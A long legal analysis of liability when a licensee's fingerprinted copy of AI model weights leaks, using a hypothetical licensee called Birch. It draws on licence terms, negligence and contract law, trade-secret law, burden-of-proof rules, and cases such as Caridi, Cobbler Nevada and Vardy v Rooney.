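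A disk image avoids this. It is an exact copy of everything on a disk, often including the remains of deleted files. The investigator calculates a hash of the image, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single bit, and gives it to both sides so that Birch could not edit the image without being detected. Birch could still have edited the disk before anyone copied it, and an image made in July may contain nothing about a theft in May if the server has since overwritten the traces. Courts can penalise a company for destroying records that it should have kept.

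Tamper-evident logs can reveal later changes to records from the earlier period. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry would break the chain. Birch could hide a change by recalculating all the later hashes, unless it had regularly sent the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as the developer or an auditor. With those hashes, the developer could check whether Birch had rewritten its May logs in July.

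Such a log guarantees only that nobody changed the entries after the system wrote them. An administrator who wanted to hide a theft could turn off logging beforehand, leaving a suspicious gap that wouldn't identify anyone. An entry that was misleading when it was written would also stay misleading. If Uber's storage had kept a perfect tamper-evident log of the October theft, it would have recorded a valid login by Uber's own provider.

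## What does a licensee owe for a copy it failed to protect?

The named licensee may owe the developer something even if the evidence shows that a stranger stole the copy, depending on what the licensee promised. Film studios obtained a very strict promise in October 2003, when members of the Academy had to sign a form to receive screeners. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California quoted the form in its judgment against Carmine Caridi, the actor who sent his tapes to a friend. Members agreed to "know, at all times, the whereabouts of all screeners" and not to let them circulate outside their home or office. They also agreed not to allow copying and never to sell the tapes or give them away.

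A member whose tape was stolen in a burglary would have broken some of these promises but not others. However good the locks were, the member would no longer know where the tape was, but they wouldn't have allowed it to circulate, at least in the ordinary sense of "allow". The passage in the judgment doesn't mention theft, require members to report it, or set a sum for a lost tape, so a robbed member couldn't have worked out from it what they owed.

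### What the Caridi judgment settled

Warner Bros. sued for copyright infringement, so it had to show that it owned the copyright and that the defendant had copied original parts of the film. The court therefore did not have to interpret the form, which was background evidence that Caridi knew how little he could do with the tapes. Because this was a default judgment, the court took as true Warner's allegations, which described deliberate copying. The court also thought the claim clearly had merit because Caridi's friend had already pleaded guilty.

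Caridi's intent also affected how much he owed. American copyright law normally sets statutory damages between $750 and $30,000 per work, and allows up to $150,000 only if the infringement was wilful. According to the Hollywood Reporter, the judge called Caridi's conduct "particularly egregious" because it was deliberate, and added $9,600 in lawyers' fees to the $300,000.

A member who lost a tape to a burglar would have copied nothing, so the studio would probably have had to sue over the broken promise instead of copyright infringement. The Caridi judgment does not show how that case would have ended. A developer may have to rely on its contract from the start, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

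### Britt Leach's objection

The actor Britt Leach, an Academy member for 17 years, signed the form but felt it treated him like a criminal. TorrentFreak's *Oscars Veteran Resigns Over DVD Screener Piracy Threat* reprints his explanation for resigning from the Academy. Leach asked what would happen if someone broke into his apartment or a worker there stole a screener. The discs came with warnings about watermarks, the FBI and Interpol, and he worried that he could go to prison.

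He then priced the precautions, only half seriously. A surveillance camera would cost $180, a trained German guard dog $7,000, an alarm service $850 and a safe up to $700, for a total of up to $8,730. A power cut could still disable the camera, and a thief could drug the dog. Leach lived on a pension, Social Security and his wife's wages, so he gave up his membership.

His fear of prison was exaggerated, because criminal copyright infringement in the United States requires wilfulness. His objection to the promise is much better. If a member has to know where every disc is at all times, a careful member who loses track of one through bad luck breaks the agreement just as a careless one does.

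Warner introduced the form because of growing concern about piracy, and it couldn't see how thousands of members stored their discs. A strict promise would spare it from proving that a member's security was inadequate. A developer is in much the same position with a licensee's servers.

### Three claims that a match can blur

After a match, a developer might say that Birch is "responsible" for the leak. This could mean any of three things, each of which requires different proof.

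| Claim about Birch | What the developer has to show | What the match contributes |
|---|---|---|
| It leaked the copy | Someone acting for Birch published the copy or handed it over on purpose | The leaked file comes from Birch's copy, but the match doesn't identify who acted |
| It guarded the copy badly | Birch owed a certain level of care, fell below it, and so caused the loss | The copy got out, but the match contains no evidence about Birch's security |
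| It agreed to bear the loss | A contract term covers the loss even without fault, and the copy left Birch's custody | Most of the proof, if there is also a delivery record |

The match is most useful when Birch has agreed to pay for any loss. The developer then doesn't need to know who took the copy, though it still has to rule out a theft from its own delivery server. Birch could owe the full loss without having done anything wrong, but people who read that a court had held it "liable for the leak" would probably think it was at fault.

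### What published licences ask for

Few contracts for confidential weights are public. One exception is Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which apply to customers who get its models through a cloud company or reseller. One clause covers customers who can access the weights. It classes the weights as "highly confidential" and requires the customer to protect them at least as strictly as its own secrets of similar sensitivity. Mistral also states in the clause that it uses measures such as watermarking to trace each model it supplies this way, but the clause does not make tracing a leaked copy to a customer proof that the customer breached the terms.

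The security duty is slightly ambiguous. Customers must "ensure" confidentiality "by implementing" security measures. "Ensure" suggests a guarantee, but a duty to take care seems the better reading, because a guarantee wouldn't need to describe the measures. Under this standard, a company that protects its own secrets badly could protect Mistral's just as badly. A separate confidentiality section closes this gap by requiring at least the care that a reasonable person would use.

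If anyone gets unauthorised access to the weights, the customer must notify Mistral immediately and report when it happened, which model it affected, how serious it was, and what the customer is doing about it. Mistral's separate terms for models on customers' own servers extend this duty to suspected access (Mistral AI, 2026). They also require the customer to take the steps Mistral reasonably requests to limit the damage, and to pay for them. This is a limited strict duty, because it applies even if the customer did nothing wrong.

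The word "immediately" is less demanding than it sounds, because Birch can't report a theft it doesn't know about. By Greig's dates, Notion first heard from Fireworks nine days after attackers reached Fireworks' development machines. If Birch's host took that long to warn it, Birch could keep its promise to the developer and the developer would still hear late. The 48-hour deadline in Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) applies instead to "serious incidents", as EU law defines them, involving models that may pose systemic risks.

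Mistral can audit customers once a year. For models on customers' own servers, it gives ten business days' notice and can check compliance with the whole agreement. Customers who buy through a reseller get 30 business days' notice, and the audit covers only whether they followed their licence and deleted their copies when the licence ended. Such an audit can catch an unlicensed installation, but Birch could easily patch a neglected server before the auditors arrived.

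Contracts also differ in how they treat staff and suppliers. The partner terms let a customer share confidential information with directors, employees and consultants who need it and have signed equally strict promises. The list doesn't include hosts, so Birch should ask before renting servers from anyone other than Mistral's cloud partners. NVIDIA's evaluation licence for its Maxine software (NVIDIA, 2024) lets a company's employees use the material from its "secure network". If an authorised user does something that would breach the agreement, the licence treats the company as having done it. Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* likewise makes a contractor responsible for its agents' compliance.

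An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses, and the indemnities in these licences apply only to third-party claims. Mistral's customers must cover claims that third parties bring against Mistral because of a customer's breach of the terms. If Birch's copy leaks and Mistral loses sales, no third party has claimed anything, so Mistral would have to sue for breach of contract instead. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) also limit the indemnity to proceedings by third parties, including governments. They contain no security standard, audit or duty to report a theft. AlphaGenome is a free model for interpreting DNA, and users may pass on its weights for non-commercial purposes, so the weights need less protection.

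Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026), for an image model that customers run themselves, also concentrate on use. Customers must report how much they use the model, must not distribute it, and must delete it when the licence ends. The terms have no clause on protecting the weights from theft. The company's general terms, the *EU Developer Terms of Service*, have a stricter clause for accounts, which makes customers responsible for all use of their account "whether or not it is authorized by you". A developer could apply the same wording to a copy of the weights, which would make the licensee responsible for any use of a stolen copy.

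Google DeepMind also puts identifiers in the weights of a free model, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. It gives the weights to non-commercial researchers who fill in a request form. According to the form, each file contains an identifier specific to that request, and Google may keep the records to investigate violations. Recipients must not share the weights outside their organisation.

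These terms have changed who holds the copies. The Ohio Supercomputer Center says on its *AlphaFold 3* page that it stopped keeping a central copy because of them. The University of Münster, in its *AlphaFold* guide, tells researchers to answer "No" when the form asks whether they will give colleagues access, so each needs their own copy. (Clemson University, however, tells its researchers that the weights are now public.) With personal copies, an identifier points to one researcher instead of a computing centre. But all the copies may still be on the same machines, under the same administrators, and one intruder could take dozens of them. A researcher whose copy leaked this way would be held responsible for the security of servers they don't control.

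### Birch's unpatched server

Suppose a software company publishes a fix for a serious flaw in its server software on April 8. Birch's policy is to install such fixes within 14 days, and it does so everywhere except on one test machine, which holds the marked copy. On May 20, 42 days after the fix came out, an intruder uses the flaw to enter the machine and copies the weights. The file appears online on July 2 and matches Birch's copy. Reliable logs show the intrusion and the download.

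Birch didn't leak the copy. It forgot to update a server, but none of its managers or staff gave the copy to anyone or decided to publish it.

Whether Birch guarded the copy badly depends first on the contract. Under terms like Mistral's, it would probably be in breach, because it protected the weights less well than the rest of its systems. If Birch had left every server unpatched for 42 days, it could argue that it had protected the weights as well as its own secrets, but it would still have to meet the reasonable-person standard. Mistral's terms also excuse failures caused by unforeseen events beyond a party's reasonable control, but this would be a poor defence because Birch could have installed the fix in April.

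Courts have long held careless parties liable for thefts they should have guarded against, so Birch might not escape liability by arguing that the thief caused the loss. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief took the householder's jewellery, and the Court of Appeal held the decorator liable. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, contains the same rule.

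The developer would still have to show what reasonable care required, which can be hard. Leading Market Technologies, a digital marketer, gave its confidential list of email addresses to a vendor, Silverpop, and hackers broke into the part of Silverpop's network that held the list. Leading Market pointed to weaknesses in Silverpop's intrusion detection, but it lost the negligence claim because it offered no evidence of the industry's normal standard or of how Silverpop fell below it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Court Rules Vendor Not Liable for Damages After Data Breach*.

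A developer suing Birch would be better prepared, because it could show that Birch broke its own 14-day rule. The developer could also cite published standards, such as the payment card industry's security standard, which requires companies that handle card data to install critical fixes within a month. Neither rule is conclusive, since a company shouldn't necessarily be worse off for setting itself a strict target, and Birch doesn't store card data. But together they are much better evidence than a list of weaknesses with no standard to compare it to.

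Other American rulings show that a company can face a negligence claim after criminals take data it holds. In *Carlos Ramirez v. The Paradies Shops, LLC* (2023), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit revived such a claim by an employee whose Social Security number ransomware attackers had taken from the company, but upheld the dismissal of his claim that the company had broken an implied contract. ArentFox Schiff's *11th Circuit Finds Standing in Data Privacy Breach Litigation* describes an earlier case in which the same court let customers of the health insurer AvMed sue after thieves took two unencrypted laptops with data on about 1.2 million people. These decisions only allowed the claims to go ahead. The claims were also brought by individuals, who can't negotiate security clauses as a developer can.

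A negligence claim may add little when there is a written contract. California law governs Mistral's partner terms for American customers, and the state's supreme court held in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022) that a party generally can't sue in negligence for purely financial losses that arise from a contract. French law governs the terms for everyone else and has a similar rule against using tort to get around a contract. Negligence matters more against Birch's host, with which the developer may have no contract, although courts are often wary of such claims when the loss is only financial.

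Suppose instead that the intruder used the flaw on April 2, before anyone had published a fix. Then Birch's delay in installing the fix later in April didn't cause the loss.

| Claim about Birch | Fix available for 42 days | No fix available yet |
|---|---|---|
| It leaked the copy | No | No |
| It guarded the copy badly | Probably | Probably not, unless something else was wrong |
| It agreed to bear the loss | Only if the contract contains such a term | Only if the contract contains such a term |

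The bottom row is the same in both columns because liability for breaking a contract doesn't normally depend on fault. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts says, "Contract liability is strict liability." English judges applied this rule harshly in *Paradine v Jane* (1647). They held that a tenant owed rent even for years when an enemy army had driven him off the land, since he could have asked for an exception when he signed the lease.

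That rule applies once Birch has broken a promise, but the court first has to decide what Birch promised. A theft that happens despite reasonable security would breach a promise that nobody else would ever obtain the copy, but not a promise of reasonable security. French law makes the same distinction between an obligation to use proper means and an obligation to achieve a result. Mistral's terms seem closer to the first, whereas a member who signed the Academy's form promised a result.

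### How much Birch would owe

A developer may recover little even for a clear breach. Leading Market also sued Silverpop for breach of contract, claiming that the theft had reduced the market value of its list. The court classed this as consequential damage, meaning a knock-on loss rather than a direct one, and the contract excluded such losses. Data Protection Report's *Recent case highlights the dangers of consequential damage waivers in IT contracts* (2016) explains that this waiver barred all damages from the vendor's data breach. The first page of the Eleventh Circuit's *Silverpop Systems, Inc. v. Leading Market Technologies, Inc* (2016) shows that the decision is unpublished, so other courts don't have to follow it.

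The case is close to a leak of model weights. A secret model, like a secret list, is valuable because competitors don't have it. If Birch's contract excluded consequential damages for both sides, the developer could prove that Birch had been careless and still recover almost nothing for the model's lost value.

Mistral's partner terms exclude consequential damages and cap total damages only for Mistral's own liability, and they don't limit either side's liability for breaching confidentiality. A customer that left the weights on an unpatched server could therefore face a claim much larger than its licence fee. American and French courts would still normally limit contract damages to losses that were foreseeable when the parties signed. French law removes that limit for deliberate or grossly negligent breaches, so even after the developer has proved a breach, the damages could depend on whether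 the customer leaked the copy deliberately or lost it through ordinary carelessness.

Time limits could also matter, because a stolen file may not surface for years. Google's AlphaGenome terms allow a claim for at least two years after the company learned, or should have learned, of the facts behind it.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law mostly targets people who wrongfully take or reveal a secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers disclosing a secret in breach of a duty to protect it, and acquiring one by "improper means", which include theft, bribery and espionage. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, prohibits unauthorised access and copying, and disclosure in breach of a confidentiality agreement. The intruder broke these rules, and Birch's managers would have too if they had posted the weights on purpose.

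Trade secret law is a poor fit for an unpatched server. Birch acquired its copy lawfully and didn't use or reveal it wrongfully. It would stretch the word "disclosed" to apply it to weights left exposed, as a developer might try to do, and both laws are concerned with people who knew or should have known that they were handling a secret wrongfully. Birch might even be able to sue the thief, because the American law counts someone with a licence in a trade secret as an owner and the European one protects anybody who lawfully controls a secret.

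The developer's own conduct also matters. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner, in the United States, or the person lawfully in control of it, in the EU, has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that gave weights to hundreds of licensees without a security clause might have no trade secret to enforce. Confidentiality terms, audits and fingerprints would all help it show that it took reasonable steps. The European wording could also make Birch's security relevant, since Birch controls its own copy, and a thief's lawyers might cite the unpatched server as evidence that the weights weren't a trade secret. That argument would be weak if every other copy was well protected, because the law doesn't require perfect security.

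### When an employee takes the copy

If one of Birch's engineers posted the weights, the developer might try to hold Birch liable as the employer, even if Birch had good security. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar leak in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented a disciplinary warning. When the company asked him to send payroll data to its outside auditors, he kept a copy and later posted almost 100,000 employees' details online. He also tried to frame a colleague, so anyone who relied on the first trace would have accused an innocent person.

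Several thousand employees sued Morrisons. The trial judge found that the company had no proper system for deleting such data from laptops, but that this hadn't caused the leak. The Supreme Court later ruled that Morrisons wasn't liable for what Skelton did. His job had given him the opportunity, but he was pursuing a personal vendetta, not his employer's business. The court also ruled that Barclays wasn't liable for assaults by a doctor who examined job applicants for the bank, because he was an independent contractor. That reasoning suggests that Birch wouldn't normally be liable in this way for its host's staff.

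American law often reaches a similar result. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employer isn't liable for an employee's independent course of conduct if the employee didn't intend it to serve any purpose of the employer. California's courts don't require such a purpose, but they ask whether the wrong grew out of the job. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), the state's supreme court held that a hospital wasn't liable for a technician who sexually assaulted a patient during an examination, even though the job had given the technician the opportunity.

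An engineer who posted the weights to hurt Birch would resemble Skelton. Putting the file in a public folder so that a colleague could test it faster would be different, because the engineer would be doing the company's work, though carelessly. The employee behind the Mistral leak, whom Mistral described as over-enthusiastic, could fit either case.

These cases don't settle what Birch owes under its licence. The Morrisons employees sued over the misuse of their personal details, not over a security agreement they had negotiated with the company. If Birch promised that its authorised users would keep the weights secret, as under NVIDIA's clause, an engineer who leaked them out of revenge would put Birch in breach, even where the Morrisons ruling would protect it from other claims. So Birch could have to pay the developer even if it didn't leak the weights itself.

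### Should a careful licensee pay?

Some invented figures help in judging whether a developer should make licensees pay for every theft. Suppose a leak of the weights would cost the developer $10 million. If Birch doesn't patch promptly, it has a 3% chance of a theft each year. Patching promptly costs $50,000 a year and lowers that chance to 1%.

| Expected yearly cost to Birch | If it pays for every theft | If it pays only for thefts that patching would have prevented |
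|---|---|---|
| Without patching | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| With patching | $150,000, including the patching | $50,000, all of it for patching |
| Saved by patching | $150,000 | $150,000 |

Both rules give Birch the same reason to patch. They differ in who pays for the thefts that happen anyway, which cost an average of $100,000 a year. The equal incentive weakens the usual claim that strict liability makes people more careful, at least for precautions that a court can identify and assess.

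The claim is stronger for precautions that a court would probably overlook. Suppose Birch could halve the remaining risk to 0.5% by deleting the copy on its test machine, at a cost of $20,000 a year in lost convenience. Deleting it would save Birch $50,000 under strict liability but nothing under a negligence rule, because a judge is unlikely to consider it careless to keep a copy on a patched test machine. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) showed that a negligence rule gives people no reason to do less of a risky activity as long as they do it carefully. Keeping extra copies of a model is such an activity. Strict liability also avoids arguments about industry standards like the one Leading Market lost.

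But strict liability works only if the licensee can pay. If Birch had $2 million in total, avoiding two percentage points of risk would be worth only $40,000 to it, less than patching costs. The other rule would fail here too. A university laboratory that asked for AlphaFold's weights couldn't realistically cover a loss of millions. If it had to promise to, it would probably do without the model, as Leach did without his screeners. A commercial licensee might buy insurance or ask for a lower fee, in which case the developer would pay for part of the risk anyway.

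Strict liability can also make the developer careless. If Birch pays for every leak of its copy, the developer has less reason to deliver the weights securely or warn Birch about a weakness in the software that comes with them. The developer may also be too quick to assume that a leaked copy was stolen after delivery.

The effect on reporting worries me less than it would without fingerprints, but it is still serious.

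Suppose Birch has patched everything, but a thief still steals the weights, and Birch notices before the file appears online. Say there is a 40% chance that the file will surface with a readable fingerprint if Birch stays silent. Under strict liability, Birch would owe $10 million if it reported the theft, but an average of $4 million if it didn't. If it owed nothing for a theft it couldn't reasonably have prevented, it could report the theft without paying.

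Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a company liable for every offence by its employees may look less hard for offences, because finding them makes punishment more likely. Birch might keep fewer logs for the same reason. A careless licensee has a reason to stay silent under either rule, so a duty based on care removes that reason only for careful licensees.

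A contract can reduce the problem by treating silence as a separate breach. With these figures, reporting would be cheaper for Birch only if it owed more than $25 million for a theft it had hidden, or less than $4 million for one it reported promptly. Better fingerprints would also help. If they raised the chance of a trace from 40% to 90%, silence would cost an average of $9 million, and a modest discount for reporting would be enough.

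Strict duties make the most sense for things Birch can always do, such as keeping a list of its copies and reporting a theft once it knows of one. Birch can't always stop a skilled intruder, so the case for making it pay even when it wasn't at fault is weaker, particularly if it is small or the developer could have prevented the theft more cheaply. A large company that negotiates a lower fee in return for taking on the whole risk has less reason to object, because it has in effect sold the developer insurance.

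## Who has to prove who leaked it?

If Birch's copy leaks and nobody finds out who took it, a court may still have to decide whether Birch is to blame. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence leaves the question open, and the standard of proof determines how sure the court has to be. In English and American civil cases, a claim usually succeeds if it is more likely true than false. German civil law sets a higher standard, requiring the judge to be convinced that the claim is true. A criminal conviction in England or the United States requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

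The burden of proof can decide the case. In the earlier example with invented figures, the match left a 5% chance that Birch's managers had decided to leak the weights and a 40% chance that an outsider had stolen them. Neither is more likely than not, so the developer loses if it has to prove that the managers did it, and Birch loses if it has to prove that an outsider did. But if Birch only has to prove that its managers didn't do it, Birch wins, because there is a 95% chance that they didn't.

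Courts and legislators have faced the same problem with internet connections, bank cards, signature keys and social media accounts, where a record identifies the holder but not the person who actually used them. The rules and cases below are analogies. None of them deals with leaked model weights, and a judge in Birch's case could decline to follow them.

### Internet connections

The company that owned the film *The Cobbler* found that someone had repeatedly downloaded and distributed it from one internet address in Portland, Oregon. The company sent 400 notices to the address and got no answer, according to Project DISCO's *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales Provides Additional Clarity on Contributory Infringement* (2018). It then sued the address's unknown holder and got the name Thomas Gonzales from the internet provider's records. Gonzales ran an adult care home, where residents and visitors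 could use the connection. He declined to give the company the names and work schedules of the people there without a court order, and questioning him under oath didn't reveal who had shared the film.

The company accused Gonzales himself, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case in August 2018. According to Stanford's *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018), the court reasoned that several people and devices may use one connection, so being its registered subscriber did not by itself support an inference that Gonzales was the infringer. The judges wrote that identifying the subscriber "solves only part of the puzzle" and that an accuser must allege "something more", as quoted in *IP Address Subscriber Isn’t Liable for Copyright Infringement* on Eric Goldman's blog. The company also had to pay $17,000 of Gonzales's legal fees, according to Bloomberg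 Law's *Adam Sandler Movie Entity Owes Legal Fees for Copyright Claim* (2018).

The company also claimed that Gonzales had contributed to the infringement by failing to police his connection after all those notices. This claim failed too, because the company did not allege that he had encouraged anyone to share the film. On that reasoning, poor security alone wouldn't make Birch a copyright infringer, although it could still put Birch in breach of its contract.

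The ruling concerns the start of a lawsuit. *How Do You Know It Was Me* explains that an accuser at that stage has no right to the other side's records but must already state facts that make the claim plausible. This could leave a wronged film company stuck, since the people it can't yet sue hold the records it needs. Another federal appeals court eased the problem in *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe* (2020) by letting a film company use a subpoena to learn whose connection it was. An internet address can therefore justify an inquiry even where it isn't enough to accuse the subscriber.

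A developer has an advantage over the film company because it has a contract with Birch. The match alone might make it plausible that Birch broke a custody duty. That claim would let the developer demand Birch's documents in discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant records. If the documents then suggested that the managers had leaked the weights on purpose, the developer could ask the court's permission to add that accusation.

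German courts expect more from the subscriber. The accuser still has to prove who shared the file, but the subscriber has a "secondary burden of explanation" and must say whether other people could have used the connection at the time, who they were and what reasonable enquiries have shown about them. If the subscriber does this, the accuser has to prove the rest, but if not, the court can treat the accusation as admitted.

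Two rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice show how far the duty goes. In 2016 the court held that a husband did not have to search his wife's computer for file-sharing software. In 2017 it held parents liable themselves after they had found out which of their three children had shared a Rihanna album but wouldn't name the child. A licensee that honestly can't identify the thief would be like the husband, while one that knew which engineer had posted the weights but covered for that person would be more like the parents.

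The defence can still be too easy, as Michael Strotzer's case showed. Someone used his internet connection to share an audio book that belonged to the publisher Bastei Lübbe. Strotzer denied doing it and said his parents, who lived with him, could also use the connection. He added that, as far as he knew, they had never heard of the audio book, and that their computer had been off at the time. The Munich Local Court dismissed the claim because the parents had access, according to Simkins' *Copyright Directive precludes family member defence to file sharing infringement*. The Regional Court thought Strotzer very likely was the infringer but considered itself bound by German case law that protected family life, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether EU law allowed this result.

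According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *The owner of an internet connection used for copyright infringements through file-sharing* (2018), an owner can't escape liability simply by naming a relative who might have had access. The law firm Wiggin explains that the CJEU objected to letting the owner do this without giving details of when and how the relative had used the connection. But EUbusiness reports that the German rule that allowed this could stand if copyright owners had another effective remedy, such as holding the connection's owner liable in some other way. The CJEU left it to the Munich court to determine whether German law offered one.

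Ten Thije (2019) places the *Bastei Lübbe* ruling in a line of cases that balance copyright against other fundamental rights. Birch would have less to weigh against copyright than Strotzer did. A company has no family life to protect from questions about its host, and Birch may have promised in its licence to control who can reach the weights. A court could therefore reasonably expect a much fuller account from Birch than from Strotzer, who lived with his parents.

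### Bank cards and signature keys

A bank can usually show that someone used a customer's card with the correct PIN, but that person might be a thief who watched the customer type it. Under Article 72 of the EU's second payment services directive (PSD2), if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank first has to prove that its system authenticated and recorded the payment properly and had no technical fault. Even then, the record is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment, acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. The bank has to produce supporting evidence of fraud or gross negligence.

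The customer must also take reasonable steps to protect the PIN and report a lost card without undue delay. If they do, PSD2 limits their share of the loss from a stolen card to €50. They bear the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or broke these duties deliberately or through gross negligence. The law thus treats the customer's fraud, their carelessness and the theft as separate matters, and the bank's record alone isn't enough to establish any of them.

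"Not necessarily" allows the record to be strong evidence in some cases. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a bank could use the record of an online payment as initial proof that the customer had authorised it only if the security system was practically impossible to defeat in general, and had been working and correctly applied in that case. A developer could hardly meet such a test by pointing to Birch's servers, since companies often lose data from ordinary servers.

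PSD2 is due for replacement, but its rules on proof still apply. Under the plan in the Council of the EU's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026), a regulation, the PSR, would contain the rules on how payments work, and a new directive, PSD3, would cover the licensing of payment companies. The Council adopted its positions on both on October 29, 2026. At the start of November, Parliament's second reading, the signature and publication were all still to come (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*). Even if the EU published it at the start of 2027, most of it wouldn't apply until about October 2028.

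The new rules don't seem to shift the burden to the customer. The European Commission's 2023 proposal repeated the evidence rule of Article 72 in almost the same words. The law firm Freshfields reports that the agreed version keeps the bank's duty to refund unauthorised payments, but lets the bank delay a refund for up to 15 business days if it has objective reasons to suspect the customer of fraud. The bank must explain its suspicion in writing and then investigate. Banks will also have to refund customers who promptly report that a fraudster posing as their bank tricked them into making a payment, unless the bank can prove that the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent.

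American law similarly makes the bank prove that a disputed debit card payment was authorised. Someone who reports a lost card within two business days of noticing generally loses no more than $50, but the limit rises to $500 if they wait longer. A licence with a discount for prompt reporting would work the same way.

A judge is unlikely to protect Birch as much as they would a bank customer. Banks design the payment system and can spread losses over millions of people, and a single customer can't negotiate the terms. PSD2 also allows banks and business customers to agree that Article 72 won't apply. If a business can waive this protection for its own bank account, it can presumably also agree to a stricter rule for the weights it licenses.

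Signature keys, which are secret files used to sign electronic documents, are closer to a copy of the weights, because companies hold them too and anyone who copies a key can use it. In 2001 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) published a model law on electronic signatures, which has no legal force unless a country adopts it. Article 8 requires the holder to take reasonable care to prevent unauthorised use of the key. A holder who knows that someone else has the key, or knows of circumstances that create a substantial risk of this, must also warn, without undue delay, people who may rely on the signature. A holder who fails in these duties bears the legal consequences, which each country sets.

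UNCITRAL had been stricter in its 1996 model law on electronic commerce. If the parties had agreed on a way to check who sent a message, and the recipient used it correctly, the recipient could treat the message as the supposed sender's. This applied even if an intruder had sent it, until the supposed sender gave notice and the recipient had had reasonable time to react. The rule made sense because a supplier who ships goods after properly checking an order has relied on the check, and somebody has to bear the loss. A developer that finds Birch's fingerprint in a leaked file hasn't relied on the fingerprint like that, because the weights were already public. There is therefore less reason to treat Birch as having published them even if it didn't.

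### Rebekah Vardy's Instagram account

An English libel case is a closer parallel to a traced leak, because the accuser had set a trap that worked much like a fingerprint. Coleen Rooney and Rebekah Vardy are media personalities married to former England footballers. Information from Rooney's private Instagram account, which had more than 300 followers, kept appearing in The Sun newspaper. In 2019 she began hiding posts from everyone except Vardy's account and putting invented news in some of them. One implied that she was travelling to look into choosing the sex of a baby, and another that her new basement had flooded. The Sun published both stories. Rooney then described the trap publicly, ending with the words "It's ……….Rebekah Vardy's account".

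Vardy sued Rooney for libel. English law doesn't require the person suing to prove that the accusation is false, so Rooney had to prove that it was substantially true. The burden was on her as the accuser, even though she was the defendant.

Rooney argued that because she had written "account", her post had a less serious meaning, and one easier to prove, than a direct accusation against Vardy. Mr Justice Warby rejected this in 2020, holding that ordinary readers would take the word as just another way of naming Vardy as the culprit. A court could read a developer's announcement that a leak "came from Birch's copy" the same way. The match would support the literal statement, but the developer might have to prove that Birch was the culprit.

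In *Vardy v Rooney*, it was easy to take the first step and trace the published stories to Vardy's account (Steyn, 2022). Instagram showed that only her account had been used to view the two posts, and Steyn, the trial judge, accepted that Rooney had told nobody about the trap.

The next question was who had used the account. Vardy said that it might have been her agent, Caroline Watt, but denied knowing about any leak. She also said that Watt had no access until November 2017, when Vardy was on a television show and couldn't post for herself. But according to login records, someone had entered the account in July 2017 with an iPhone 5s, a model that Vardy didn't use. Logins from the same place continued until March 2020, even after Vardy changed her password in October 2019, so this person had permission. Steyn concluded that it was probably Watt. The account had only two regular users,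 since a third person had used it briefly on one day and there was good evidence that nobody had broken into it.

Watt was more likely than Vardy to have contacted the newspaper, because surviving messages showed that she usually dealt with journalists for Vardy. In January 2019, for example, Vardy pointed her to a post about Rooney's damaged car, and Watt passed the information to a reporter at The Sun.

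The hardest step was linking the account holder to her agent's leaks. Two computer forensics experts had examined the parties' data, but Steyn found that technical evidence could not establish who was responsible. She relied mainly on messages between Vardy and Watt. About four hours after the first invented post, Vardy raised it with Watt, and soon wondered whether Rooney had posted it to see if anyone would give it to the media. The same evening she sent Watt news of another footballer's arrest to pass on, adding "I want paying for this". Steyn found much of Vardy's evidence implausible, and thought it significant that she hadn't called Watt as a witness. She concluded that Watt had probably passed on the posts with Vardy's knowledge and approval, and Vardy lost her claim.

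Without the messages, the same trap would have led only to an account that two people used. The evidence in Birch's case could easily be just as limited. The fingerprint would identify Birch's copy, and the login records might identify an administrator at its host, but showing that Birch's managers asked the administrator to leak the file would require messages, payments or a witness.

The judgment is less convincing on posts outside the trap. Steyn also held Vardy and Watt responsible for leaking several posts that all of Rooney's followers could see, partly because of what she had found about the invented ones. It is reasonable to infer from a pattern, but each of those leaks could have had another source. Steyn recognised this limit. She thought it quite possible that Watt had supplied some posts about a weekend away, but she left them out of her findings. One of Rooney's companions had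 also shared those posts with about 800 followers of her own. Rooney had also attributed a third story, about a return to television, to Vardy's account. The journalist who wrote it gave evidence that Vardy wasn't his source, and Rooney conceded the point.

Rooney also argued that publishing the accusation was in the public interest. This defence failed because she hadn't given Vardy a chance to respond before publishing. Rooney had expected a denial, but Steyn didn't accept this as an excuse. Rooney still won because she had proved her accusation. A developer that publicly accused Birch without first asking for a response could lose if it couldn't prove the accusation.

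### When the records are gone

Many of the messages between Vardy and Watt had disappeared. Vardy said their WhatsApp chat vanished from her phone in October 2019, when her computer crashed while she was sending the chat to her lawyers. A text version survived without the images. Rooney's expert explained that WhatsApp plays no part in uploading an exported file, and that a damaged database would have stopped the whole app from working instead of removing particular chats. Vardy also got rid of the laptop after her lawyers told her to preserve everything. Watt's phone fell into the sea from a boat in August 2021, the same month the court had ordered its inspection.

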